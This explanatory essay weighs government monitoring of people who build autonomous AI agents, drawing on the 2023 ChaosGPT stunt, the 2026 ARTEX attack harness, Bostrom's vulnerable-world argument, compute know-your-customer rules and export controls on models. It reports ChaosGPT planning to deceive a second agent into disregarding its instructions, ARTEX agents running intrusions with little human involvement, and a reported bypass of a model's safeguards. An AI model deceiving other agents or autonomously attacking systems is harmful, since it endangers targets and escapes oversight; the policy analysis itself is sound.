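# Should governments monitor individuals who build autonomous AI agents?

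## The question and the two cases that raised it

Monitoring people who build autonomous AI agents is a proposed task for police and security agencies. The agencies would try to learn what private individuals are doing when they publicly build or release software that acts on its own, especially when they announce a harmful aim for it. Monitoring here ranges from reading public posts to covert surveillance. A builder writes, configures or publishes an agent. The user, who runs it against a target, may be someone else, and much of the dispute depends on that difference.

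There are roughly three camps. One wants governments to monitor the people who build autonomous agents. Another would rather control what builders need, chiefly computing power and access to AI models. The third would leave builders alone until someone does harm, and focus on catching attackers and strengthening defences. The debate began in April 2023 over a stunt called ChaosGPT. It became pressing in autumn 2026, when hackers in several countries turned out to be using ARTEX, a free tool that a single developer had published that July.

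### What one person can put together

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, borrows a similar definition from IBM: a system that can "accomplish a specific goal with limited supervision". A language model cannot do this alone because it only takes in and produces text. A programmer turns it into an agent by adding a harness, a program that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop.

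The harness runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a way to write files. The model replies with the name of a tool and what to do with it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to its record of the job, and sends the record back to the model for the next step. This continues until the model's output marks the goal as reached or the user stops the program. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike compared the model to a car's engine and the harness to the chassis, frame and wheels. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls much the same thing scaffolding and expects it to become the main sign of a dangerous attacker. It reasons that many hackers will soon ask models for the same techniques, so the ones who stand out will be those whose scaffolding links the stages of an attack without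 their involvement.

The engine comes in two forms. Some companies keep a model on their own servers and let customers send it requests over the internet. Such a company can see the requests, refuse some of them and close an account. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run on their own machines. After the download no company sees the requests, and the publisher has no way of calling the copies back. (The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people rent a server or pay a hosting company to run one, which brings an outside business back into the picture.)

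Building an agent takes a harness from a code-sharing site, a model by subscription or download, and a computer. All of these are legal and ordinary. Most are also dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, and security software is the clearest example. Companies hire specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing, and criminals use much the same techniques to break in. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, says that AI-driven testing tools lower the skill attackers need and speed up the break-in.

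### ChaosGPT, April 2023

In early April 2023 an anonymous person posted a video of an AI agent they had named ChaosGPT and given five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The agent ran on Auto-GPT, a new open-source program that connected OpenAI's GPT models to web search and to files that served as memory, and that could start other AI agents to help. Auto-GPT normally paused for its user's approval between steps, but this user turned on its "continuous" mode, in which it would run without pausing until it had finished the job.

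Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that ChaosGPT first planned to find the most destructive weapons available to humans and work out how to use them. Viewers could follow along because Auto-GPT printed the model's reasoning at each step. ChaosGPT searched Google for "most destructive weapons" and concluded from a news article that the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device the Soviet Union tested in 1961, was the most destructive. It then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. Next, it started a second agent, running on the older GPT-3.5 model, to research deadly weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT made a plan to deceive it and have it disregard its instructions. The plan failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google.

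When Vice reported on it, its effect on the outside world amounted to two tweets from an account with 19 followers. One described human beings as destructive and selfish and included the line "There is no doubt that we must eliminate them". Twitter later suspended the account. The Vice reporter found the episode funny, but a member of Auto-GPT's online forum posted the video with the comment "This is not funny", and some people called for the user's prosecution.

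There was little apparent danger in the episode itself. The agent had a search engine, some files and a Twitter account, and anyone could have found the same information within a minute. Only its prose was menacing, and a language model will write that way when its instructions cast it as a villain. The video doesn't establish what the user intended. It could be a joke, a bid for attention, a demonstration of what careless people might do with such tools or, less plausibly, the expression of a sincere wish.

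### ARTEX, July to December 2026

ARTEX's release attracted much less attention. A developer who writes in Chinese published it on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and described it as a tool for authorised security testing within agreed limits. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates the release to July 2026, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts it in August. Within ten weeks, ARTEX had collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, which is a respectable number for a specialist tool but not enough to make the news.

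ARTEX is a harness with no AI model of its own. It works with whichever model the user connects, including hosted models from Anthropic or OpenAI and Chinese models, several of which are open-weight. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and agents with different specialities divide up the work. The FBI found mostly Chinese models on attackers' installations, which it attributed to their low cost, adequate ability and lack of visible safeguards when a request looks like a penetration test.

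Misuse began almost at once, by August at the latest according to the FBI, which lists targets including finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and telecommunications. The first case to make headlines was in South Korea. AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that from late September at least nine banks there disclosed attacks or were named as targets in local reports. Police opened an investigation and President Lee Jae-myung called for a robust response. According to the FBI, the attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike assessed that the suspect was probably a 26-year-old man in China who had used two off-the-shelf products, ARTEX and Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code.

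States have used it too. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes a break-in at ConnectWise, which sells IT management software, to a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft's researchers as saying the group could "reach more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". A tenant is one organisation's separate area in a cloud service.

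How bad that was depends on what "reach" means. The FBI wrote that the compromise enabled access to the 2,250 tenants. A Kansas news site reprinted the notice six days later, and in that version (Salina Post, *FBI warning*, 2026) the same sentence refers to "attempted sign-ins", which is a much smaller claim. The second wording fits better with Microsoft's account in Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026). Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting failed, though the group gained lasting high-level access at "many organizations", in several instances within three hours of first choosing the target.

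Greig reports that Amazon identified a third kind of ARTEX user in November. Amazon found that several groups with links to China were running ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models. The groups charged the computing for further thefts to the accounts they had already stolen.

On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike went public about the Korean suspect, the developer announced on GitHub that ARTEX would become closed-source, with no further public versions and no support. The developer wrote that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent" (quoted in Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*), denied any connection with the attacks, opposed illegal use of the software and accepted no responsibility for what others had done with it. The original page then disappeared.

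By then it made little difference. Other people had copied the code, altered it and put it back online, and the FBI also mentions a commercial version. Microsoft told ABC News that other developers had translated the Chinese interface. Cox spoke to several people who were still distributing the code in late November, and one of their answers became the title of a companion newsletter, *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026). These redistributors complicate the question of whom to monitor, because they count as builders too and they published the code knowing what the original author may not have known in July.

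### How widely it spread

Nobody knows how many people run ARTEX. Researchers can count only the control panels that operators have left visible on the open internet. The FBI reported over 1,600 of these for early November. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026), written for the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 1,465 machines. *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published the same day by the security firm Check Point, reports 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public when the firm looked. These counts agree fairly well. They leave out every installation behind a firewall, so the real total is certainly higher, but they include people doing lawful testing, so the number of attackers could be much lower.

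ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), summarising a report by The Hacker News, gives a later count of 8,427 exposed panels between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90 per cent) first appeared after the developer withdrew the tool. The count is a running total over almost six months, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier snapshots, and operators who moved to a new server may be counted twice. Researchers and professional testers also installed ARTEX to study it, and presumably more of them did so once it was famous. Even so, the withdrawal clearly did not stop people from installing the tool.

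Security companies saw ARTEX as part of a larger change. In September, a Google report had described the more advanced attackers as only beginning to move from asking a chatbot for help to running agents. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), from the end of October, already offers guidance for cleaning up after such intrusions, and its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from 16 November, describes attackers increasingly deploying frameworks in which several agents work together. All these firms sell protection against the attacks they describe, which is a reason to trust their counts more than their characterizations.

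### The two FBI notices

The FBI issued its first public notice on ARTEX on 13 November 2026. It covered the history above and how organisations could recognise an intrusion and reduce the damage. It drew heavily on what security companies had already published; the three-hour figure, for instance, had appeared in Microsoft's report three weeks earlier. The notice came out during a run of large technology failures, including a Microsoft 365 outage and a nationwide halt to US flights, and some readers suspected a connection. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) found no evidence linking ARTEX to the outages.

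The FBI issued the second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), on 5 December. A presidential order prescribes "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the title does not refer to machines cleverer than people. This time the bureau drew on reports from victims and on its own investigations. It called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks, and said that campaigns since at least October had hit critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) highlights the main advice, which is to let systems automatically cut off stolen credentials and isolate infected machines, and to have staff review the response afterwards.

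Both notices address the organisations that might come under attack. The FBI announced no arrests or charges in December and did not say who was responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). It also did not name the agencies targeted, although the US cybersecurity agency CISA had said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

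### An aim without means, and means without an aim

ChaosGPT had an extremely harmful declared aim but almost no capability. An officer reading public posts in April 2023 would have noticed it within a day and, on looking into it, found that it had only a search engine and a Twitter account. ARTEX had real capability and no declared harmful aim, and the same officer in July 2026 would have seen it as another security-testing tool on a site with many of them.

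The people involved also had different roles. ChaosGPT's user did not write Auto-GPT, but configured it, chose its goals and ran it. With ARTEX, the developer wrote the harness and strangers supplied the targets. Check Point, which saw inside some attackers' control panels, found that the attackers often set an objective and then left the agents to pursue it with very little involvement. An agency that knew everything about the developer would still have known nothing about the 26-year-old in the Korean case or about Storm-0940.

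Meyers told ABC News that a few years ago many would-be hackers had the intent but lacked the skill, and that "now you only need the intent to be successful". This is somewhat overstated, since most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, and Meyers himself says that the agents exploit familiar kinds of weakness that defenders know how to fix. Still, he seems right that skill matters less than it did. That raises the possibility of someone who announces a goal like ChaosGPT's and has a tool like ARTEX to pursue it, a combination found in neither case. No such tool was available to that person in 2023, but by December 2026 one was free.

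### A ladder of possible measures

An agency that wanted to act on any of this could choose from several measures, some more intrusive than others.

1. Reading public posts. Officers look at what a builder has put in the open, such as code, videos and social media. They contact nobody and demand nothing. This would have turned up both the ChaosGPT video and the ARTEX page, with its description of a tool for authorised testing.

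2. An official check, meaning a low-level contact such as a letter, a call or a visit, without an arrest or a search. An officer asks what the project is for and perhaps explains where the law draws the line. The officer needs a name and an address to do it, and ChaosGPT's user had given neither.

3. A register of builders. Anyone who makes or publishes certain kinds of agent would have to tell the authorities who they are, somewhat as states license the people who handle enriched uranium. A register takes in everyone in the category, including the harmless majority, and somebody has to define the category. Auto-GPT was a general-purpose program, and every person who downloaded it and typed in a goal had configured an agent.

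4. Compelled records. The agency orders a company to hand over what it holds on a person: account details from a social network, logs from a code-sharing site, requests sent to a hosted AI model. With an anonymous builder this step may have to come before a visit, even though it intrudes more. It yields little about someone who runs an open-weight model on a machine at home.

5. Covert surveillance. Officers intercept messages, search devices in secret, or send an informant or undercover officer into the builder's circle. Of the five measures this one has the best chance of revealing a plan that the builder has never posted anywhere. It also exposes the most of that person's life, along with the lives of friends and family who have built nothing, and the people under watch cannot object to what they do not know about.

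## The case for checking on people who announce harmful aims

The people who wanted ChaosGPT's user prosecuted in April 2023 were worried about later attempts. In an online argument among people who follow AI safety, one participant reasoned that telling an AI to hurt everybody and then laughing when it failed was becoming a joke, which would end badly once somebody repeated it with a more capable system. On this view, people should treat such attempts as unacceptable while they are still harmless.

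One participant replied that the law already covers this. Someone who rolls a boulder down a hill is guilty of manslaughter if it kills a person and of reckless endangerment if it could have, and the same should hold when the danger comes from software. The participant thought the video had done a lot of good by letting the public watch a machine think about killing them, but still wanted such projects shut down before the systems improved. Punishment reduces bad behaviour but doesn't eliminate it, so somebody would also have to detect and stop malicious agents. Another participant expected no law until something went wrong, because until then late-night comedians would mock any politician who proposed one.

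The most drastic proposal was global monitoring, including breaking all encryption. Its proposer argued that anyone can start an agent and that defence is harder than attack. A critic replied that this would break the internet without solving the problem, and that OpenAI could monitor how people used its models while security firms dealt with the public ones. The proposer admitted being uncomfortable with how totalitarian the idea was, and later regretted including it.

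As long as harm mostly follows from what users want, a declared wish to cause it is some evidence of danger, provided the person means it. One objection was that a sufficiently capable agent might be dangerous whatever its user asked for, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. If so, there is as much reason to check on a person who asks an agent to make cookies as on one who asks for chaos. This is a serious worry about AI in general, but in the ARTEX break-ins, people chose to attack and the agents helped them do it.

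### Why the least careful builder decides

The worry about copycats holds even if only one person goes ahead, and there is a small theoretical literature on how easily that can happen. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group in which every member wants what is best for everyone and any member can take a step that affects all the others. It shows that if each member relies on personal judgement alone, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group.

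People judge the same action differently, and the person who takes it is whoever is most optimistic about it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder has probably paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a programmer who publishes a tool that a hundred equally able colleagues chose to keep private has probably been too optimistic about publishing it.

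Suppose that publishing a certain hacking agent would do more harm than good, that N people could write it, and that each has an independent chance e of wrongly deciding that it is fine to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − (1 − e)^N. If e is 1 per cent, that chance is about 10 per cent for ten people, 63 per cent for a hundred and over 99 per cent for five hundred. Real programmers read the same news and talk to each other, so their mistakes are not independent, which lowers these figures somewhat. But AI makes such tools easier to write, which increases N.

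Everyone else's restraint then achieves nothing, because the code has been released and, as with ARTEX, copies outlive the original. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recommends that people in this position give weight to what the others think before acting. An official check could be seen as a crude way of forcing this, since the officer brings a second opinion, though quite possibly from someone who knows less about the software than the builder does.

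The curse, however, is about people with good intentions, so it fits ARTEX's developer, who professed to have them, much better than it fits anyone who announces a plan to destroy humanity. The arithmetic still applies to malicious people, since one is enough to cause harm, but the remedy doesn't, because telling someone who wants to do harm that others disapprove won't help.

*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) covers both kinds of people under the Rogue Programmer problem, in which the danger may come from one "amoral, misguided, naïve, or malevolent individual". The paper is about human-level AI, but its example is a Chinese scientist who altered human eggs using gene-editing techniques that others had developed and shared freely. Large advances usually rest on the work of many people, so a rogue only has to supply the last step and ignore any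 limits the others agreed on. Nobody can enforce those limits when ideas and technology circulate freely. ARTEX's description limited it to authorised testing, and attackers ignored that limit.

*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone usually doesn't turn out badly in practice, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle. Security researchers, for example, have often published flaws against the wishes of the company responsible, and users were safer because the company then had to fix them. A policy of checking on everyone whose peers disapprove would include these researchers too. Limiting checks to people who have announced a harmful aim avoids most of this problem, but it also leaves out most of the people that the unilateralist's curse is about.

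### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the papers on the curse, made a much more ambitious argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but it keeps drawing and cannot put a ball back.

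His best-known illustration is "easy nukes". Building a nuclear weapon takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to produce that in practice only states manage it. Nobody knew this fact about physics in advance. Bostrom asks what would have happened if sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass could set off a nuclear explosion. Almost everyone would still not have wanted to blow up a city, but among billions of people some would have, a few of them even at the cost of their own lives. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". The threat of prison doesn't deter them, and arresting them after an attack doesn't undo the damage.

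The hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, countries cannot reliably solve their common problems, and people have a wide range of motives. The possible ways out are to hold back dangerous technology, change what people want, police preventively, or build strong global governance. Bostrom sees limited promise in slowing technology or changing motives. For easy nukes, that leaves policing good enough to catch nearly every attempt before it succeeds.

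*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recounts a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that new technologies act over ever larger areas and so expose the whole world to misuse starting anywhere. He thought that suppressing harmful technologies one at a time would not work, because science and technology are so intertwined that only the "total elimination of all technological progress" would be enough. He also thought that military secrecy lasts "perhaps half a decade". If he was right, a government that cannot prevent a tool from existing has some reason to look at who is using it.

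Bostrom takes the idea to its extreme by describing a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software screens the recordings, and officers step in when someone seems to be building a weapon. The tag's name is ironic, and Bostrom has serious reservations about the system. It could make a tyranny permanent, and a global government strong enough to run it could itself be catastrophic. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim to know that it is true. Even if it is true, he says, people would still have to weigh this reason for surveillance against the reasons against it.

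ARTEX is easy to use, but it is not an easy nuke. Most of Storm-0940's attempts with it failed, and a company can patch its software, while a city has no comparable defense against a nuclear explosion. The same inventions also help defenders, which the urn picture makes easy to forget. Governments and large companies will usually have stronger AI than a lone builder, and they may be able to use it to make the world more robust before the builder catches up. They might also fail, since they have to protect everything and an attacker needs only one way in. The outcome of this race is uncertain, whereas in the urn picture it is settled once the ball is drawn.

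The main problem with using Bostrom's argument to justify visiting people who announce harmful aims is that it supports a different policy. People in the apocalyptic residual don't have to post videos about their plans. If the technology were as dangerous as easy nukes, catching only those who did would leave the world almost as vulnerable as before, and the argument would call for watching everybody. If the technology is less dangerous, the argument doesn't apply, and the case for a visit has to rest on more ordinary costs and benefits.

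### When the tool supplies the skill

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike argues that hackers now need only intent, because "capability has been outsourced" to the harness. Guillaume Valadon of the security firm GitGuardian, also speaking to ABC News, said of ARTEX, "Even my grandmother can use it, and she doesn't have a laptop."

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 wants to carry out a serious cyberattack, that one in 1,000 has the skill, and that the two are independent. In a population of a billion, 10,000 people have the wish but only ten also have the skill. If a free tool raises the share with enough skill to one in ten, 1,000 people have both, even though no more people want to attack than before. Skill took years to acquire, so the lack of it used to stop many people who wanted to do harm. Once it no longer does, an agency has to look harder at intent, which is the best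 argument for taking announcements of harmful aims more seriously in 2026 than in 2023.

Meyers does not draw this conclusion. His view that defenders already know how to deal with these attacks would be a reason to spend the money on defence.

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) offers a more detailed proposal for finding dangerous projects early. It argues that the United States and its allies should prepare for "what the worst people in the world might do" with advanced AI. Governments would have to work with AI companies to build and test models capable of terrible harm, under tight security. In the paper's view, companies would not do this on their own because it isn't profitable and they lack the classified information. The work would help governments develop countermeasures and recognise signs that someone else is building such models. These signs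 "can guide intelligence collection and cue warnings".

Zelikow and colleagues are concerned with hostile states, companies and models, and they do not rule out groups outside any government that train their own models. Their method could be extended to individual builders. An agency would build a few hacking agents, learn what distinguishes one meant for crime from one meant for testing, and then look for those features. They would be a better guide than announcements, which pranksters make and careful criminals avoid, but looking for them would also extend monitoring well beyond people who have said anything threatening. Zelikow and colleagues also think that the experts who assess a model's risks should not be the ones who weigh them against its benefits, and that this decision belongs to democratic governance. By the same reasoning, an office that is good at spotting alarming code should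 not have the final say on which people to check on.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether a particular check makes sense can be put as a small calculation. Let p be the chance that the person would go on to cause serious harm if left alone, q the chance that a check would prevent it, and H the size of the harm in money. A check then prevents pqH of harm on average. If it costs c in total, including the cost to the person's liberty, it pays when pqH is greater than c, or

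p > c / (qH).

If c = $5,000, q = 0.1 and H = $100 million, then qH is $10 million, and the check is worth its cost when the person has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being dangerous. Someone who has publicly announced a wish to destroy humanity and has a working hacking agent might well exceed that low threshold.

All three inputs are guesses. The $5,000 might cover some days of staff time, but there is no market price for having the police ask about your hobby. The 0.1 assumes that one dangerous person in ten would give up, or get caught, because of a visit. The $100 million is meant to be the average damage from people who really try, and since many attempts fail it may be too high. Changing one guess at a time moves the bar a long way:

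| Change from the example | The check pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000 |
| Cost of $50,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 per cent chance that the check works | 1 in 200 |
| Harm of $1 million | 1 in 20 |
| Harm of $10 billion | 1 in 200,000 |

A visit to ChaosGPT's user would have wasted money even if the user had meant every word. If we assume, generously, that ChaosGPT could have done $10,000 of damage, the probability p needed to justify the visit is 5, and no probability can be greater than 1. An announced aim is a reason to check on someone only when there is also some means of carrying it out.

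At the break-even rate of 1 in 2,000, an agency that makes 20,000 visits meets ten dangerous people and stops one of them. It spends $100 million to prevent $100 million of harm, and 19,990 of the visits go to people who were never going to hurt anyone. The result depends heavily on the part of c that represents the loss to these people, which is also the hardest part to estimate. Breaking even only means that a check is no worse than doing nothing, and the same $5,000 might prevent more harm if a hospital spent it on updating its software.

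### From a visit to watching everyone

The modest version of this policy applies to people who have publicly declared a harmful aim and seem to have some means of pursuing it. An officer reads what they posted, contacts them and asks about it. Under the sweeping version, the government watches everyone who builds or runs agents, whatever they have said. Many people who could accept the modest version reject it because they expect it to become the sweeping one.

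The formula gives them some support. For a harm of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the probability needed to justify a visit drops to 1 in 2 billion. It is hard to be sure that a randomly chosen stranger is below that, so anyone who takes catastrophe seriously and keeps the other numbers fixed will want to visit everybody.

But the other numbers change when the policy extends to people who have made no threats. An officer who visits a random programmer has no threatening post to ask about, so the chance of preventing anything is minute. If it is one in a million, the threshold for a visit in the $100 trillion case rises back to 1 in 20,000, and nobody thinks that one programmer in 20,000 is about to cause a catastrophe on that scale. Covert surveillance would be better than random visits at finding plans, but it is far more expensive, and it also affects people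 who are never visited by making them careful about what they write and build. So it is consistent to support visiting people who announce harmful aims and oppose monitoring everyone who builds autonomous agents.

Keeping the policy narrow is harder than making it consistent. Eventually someone who announced nothing will carry out an attack, and the agency will face pressure to monitor more people. Even checking only on people who announce harmful aims may require more than a visit, since an officer must first get an anonymous builder's name from a company. Supporters' best answer is a firm rule that only a person's own public words can start a check, and that any further step needs new evidence about that person. Police already follow up public threats of violence without monitoring everyone who speaks in public, so such a rule can hold, at least where courts and legislators are willing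 to defend it.

The rule of checking only on people who announce harmful aims has to hold in awkward cases too. ARTEX's developer announced no such aim, so no officer would have checked on them in July 2026.

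## The case for controlling computing power and model access instead

Nobody had to declare a harmful aim to run ARTEX, but most users probably had to open an account with a company. The harness needs a model, and the model needs a machine to run on. Anyone who lacks either one gets it from a company that knows something about its customers, bills them and can cut them off. The second camp wants governments to set rules for these companies, which rent out computing power or sell access to AI models. Officials would learn of an individual only if that person did something a company had to refuse or report.

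The main advantage of controlling computing power and model access is that it could work even on people who keep quiet about their plans. Governments would also supervise a fairly small number of companies instead of an unknown number of builders. But the controls fail when a builder doesn't need those companies for computing power or models.

### Banking rules for data centres

Know-your-customer rules require a business to verify its customers' identities and to report or refuse some of them. US banks have been subject to such rules for decades to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar rules for companies that provide compute, the chips and data-centre capacity needed to train or run AI models.

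Egan and Heim's scheme sets a threshold, a total number of computing operations above which the rules apply. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into operations, so they can apply the threshold without looking at customers' data. Egan and Heim suggest starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. That much computing cost an estimated $50 million.

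A good AI chip of 2023 can realistically do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10^18 an hour. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold comes to about 14 million chip-hours, or 5,000 chips running for nearly four months. A customer of that size usually has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows about the order in advance. Egan and Heim would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold for customers whose use grows towards it.

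Next, the provider checks the customer's identity. The customer supplies its company registration, a list of its directors, and the names, birth dates, home addresses and ID numbers of the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider compares these with government registries and asks in general terms what the computing is for. It then reports customers who fit a "high-risk" profile that the government has defined. The profile might include unexplained funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or an order far larger than current leading models require.

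In the last step, the provider turns away customers on official blacklists and cuts off anyone who crosses the threshold without completing the check. The government could also order it to stop serving a customer who breaks the rules. Egan and Heim see this as a big advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can switch off rented computing at any time, but nobody can recall a chip once it has left the country.

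The banking precedent is only partly encouraging. US banks mostly ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston prompted them to comply. Customers then learned to split large cash deposits into sums below the $10,000 reporting limit. A developer could similarly split a training run among several accounts or providers. To detect this, providers would have to share information with each other, which competition law might restrict. Complying with financial-crime rules cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, though a compute scheme would be far cheaper because only a handful of customers would cross the threshold.

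Egan and Heim admit that their proposal would miss smaller harmful models. They point out that some models that need little computing already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons or help with cyberattacks. Lowering the threshold to catch them all would burden the industry and produce more information than anyone could use, so they leave these risks to other safeguards, such as intelligence work on known bad actors.

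A more basic problem with applying the scheme to people who build agents is that it is about training models. Egan and Heim explicitly set aside the computing used to run a finished model, and running one is all an ARTEX user does. Someone who rents one chip for a month uses 720 chip-hours, about one twenty-thousandth of the threshold.

They do mention a tiered version, with a light identity check for all cloud customers and the full procedure only for the top tier. The light check would reach some ARTEX users. Before an attack, it would give the provider a name attached to a rented server that looks like millions of others. Afterwards, it could help the police trace the server to a person. But Amazon found groups running ARTEX on stolen accounts, where the name on file is the victim's.

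### What the United States has done about cloud customers

The plan for the light version dates back to January 2021. At the end of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify and record who their foreign customers are, to combat hacking. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 that covered US providers and the foreign firms that resell their services. It would also have made them report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

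The reporting requirement relied on a 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025, before Commerce had made the rule final. The identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, so they kept their legal basis, but they are only a proposal and cloud companies have no duty to follow them. Even a final rule of this kind would not cover Americans who rent from American companies or Chinese attackers who rent from Chinese companies.

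The government has since gone further with large Chinese companies. Export controls stopped them from buying the best US chips, but for years they could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Egan and Heim described this gap in 2023. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained the rule that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Egan and Heim had argued against a blanket ban on such rentals because they expected Chinese customers to turn to their own suppliers.

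The November rule is about companies that need a great deal of computing power. It would not have affected the 26-year-old suspected of the Korean bank attacks, except perhaps by slowing the laboratories whose models such a person might download.

### Bans, identity checks and vetted access

AI companies are better placed than cloud companies to notice a harmful agent because they receive its requests. ChaosGPT, for example, sent every step of its plan to OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could have stopped it by closing one account.

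Closing accounts is the basic tool for controlling access to models. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes disabling the offender's account, banning that person's other accounts and trying to detect new ones, with a right of appeal. A banned user can still come back under another name. Identity checks make this harder because the company can ban a person rather than just an email address, though someone with a stolen or borrowed identity can still get through. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked developers for government-issued ID before they can use some of its more advanced models through their own software.

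Vetted access is a stricter approach, in which a company offers its strongest model only to organisations it has approved and gives everyone else a version with more safeguards. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That spring, about 50 companies had a preview of it, and Anthropic wanted to raise the number to 120. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House objected to the expansion on security grounds and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the additional companies and the government. Anthropic denied that it lacked the computing power.

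The White House had no legal power to stop the expansion and no stated threshold for doing so. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. It quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Some critics feared that officials would use such a regime to hold back models whose politics they disliked, or to extract favours from companies.

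### The export controls of June 2026

Government control of access became more formal on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a model built on the same technology for general use. The requirement covered foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, a US company had reportedly warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that would open up their full hacking ability. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. It said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

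The National Security Agency, which had been using Mythos, was among those who lost access. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of what it called "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models.

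Lawyers found the episode very odd. The Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions, the last in 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order thrown out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. This led some people to suspect the government of singling out Anthropic, with which it was already in a dispute over military use.

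The June controls prove that a government can have a hosted model switched off worldwide within a day, which it could never do with ARTEX. But this is a blunt measure, because the order cut off defenders as well as any attackers.

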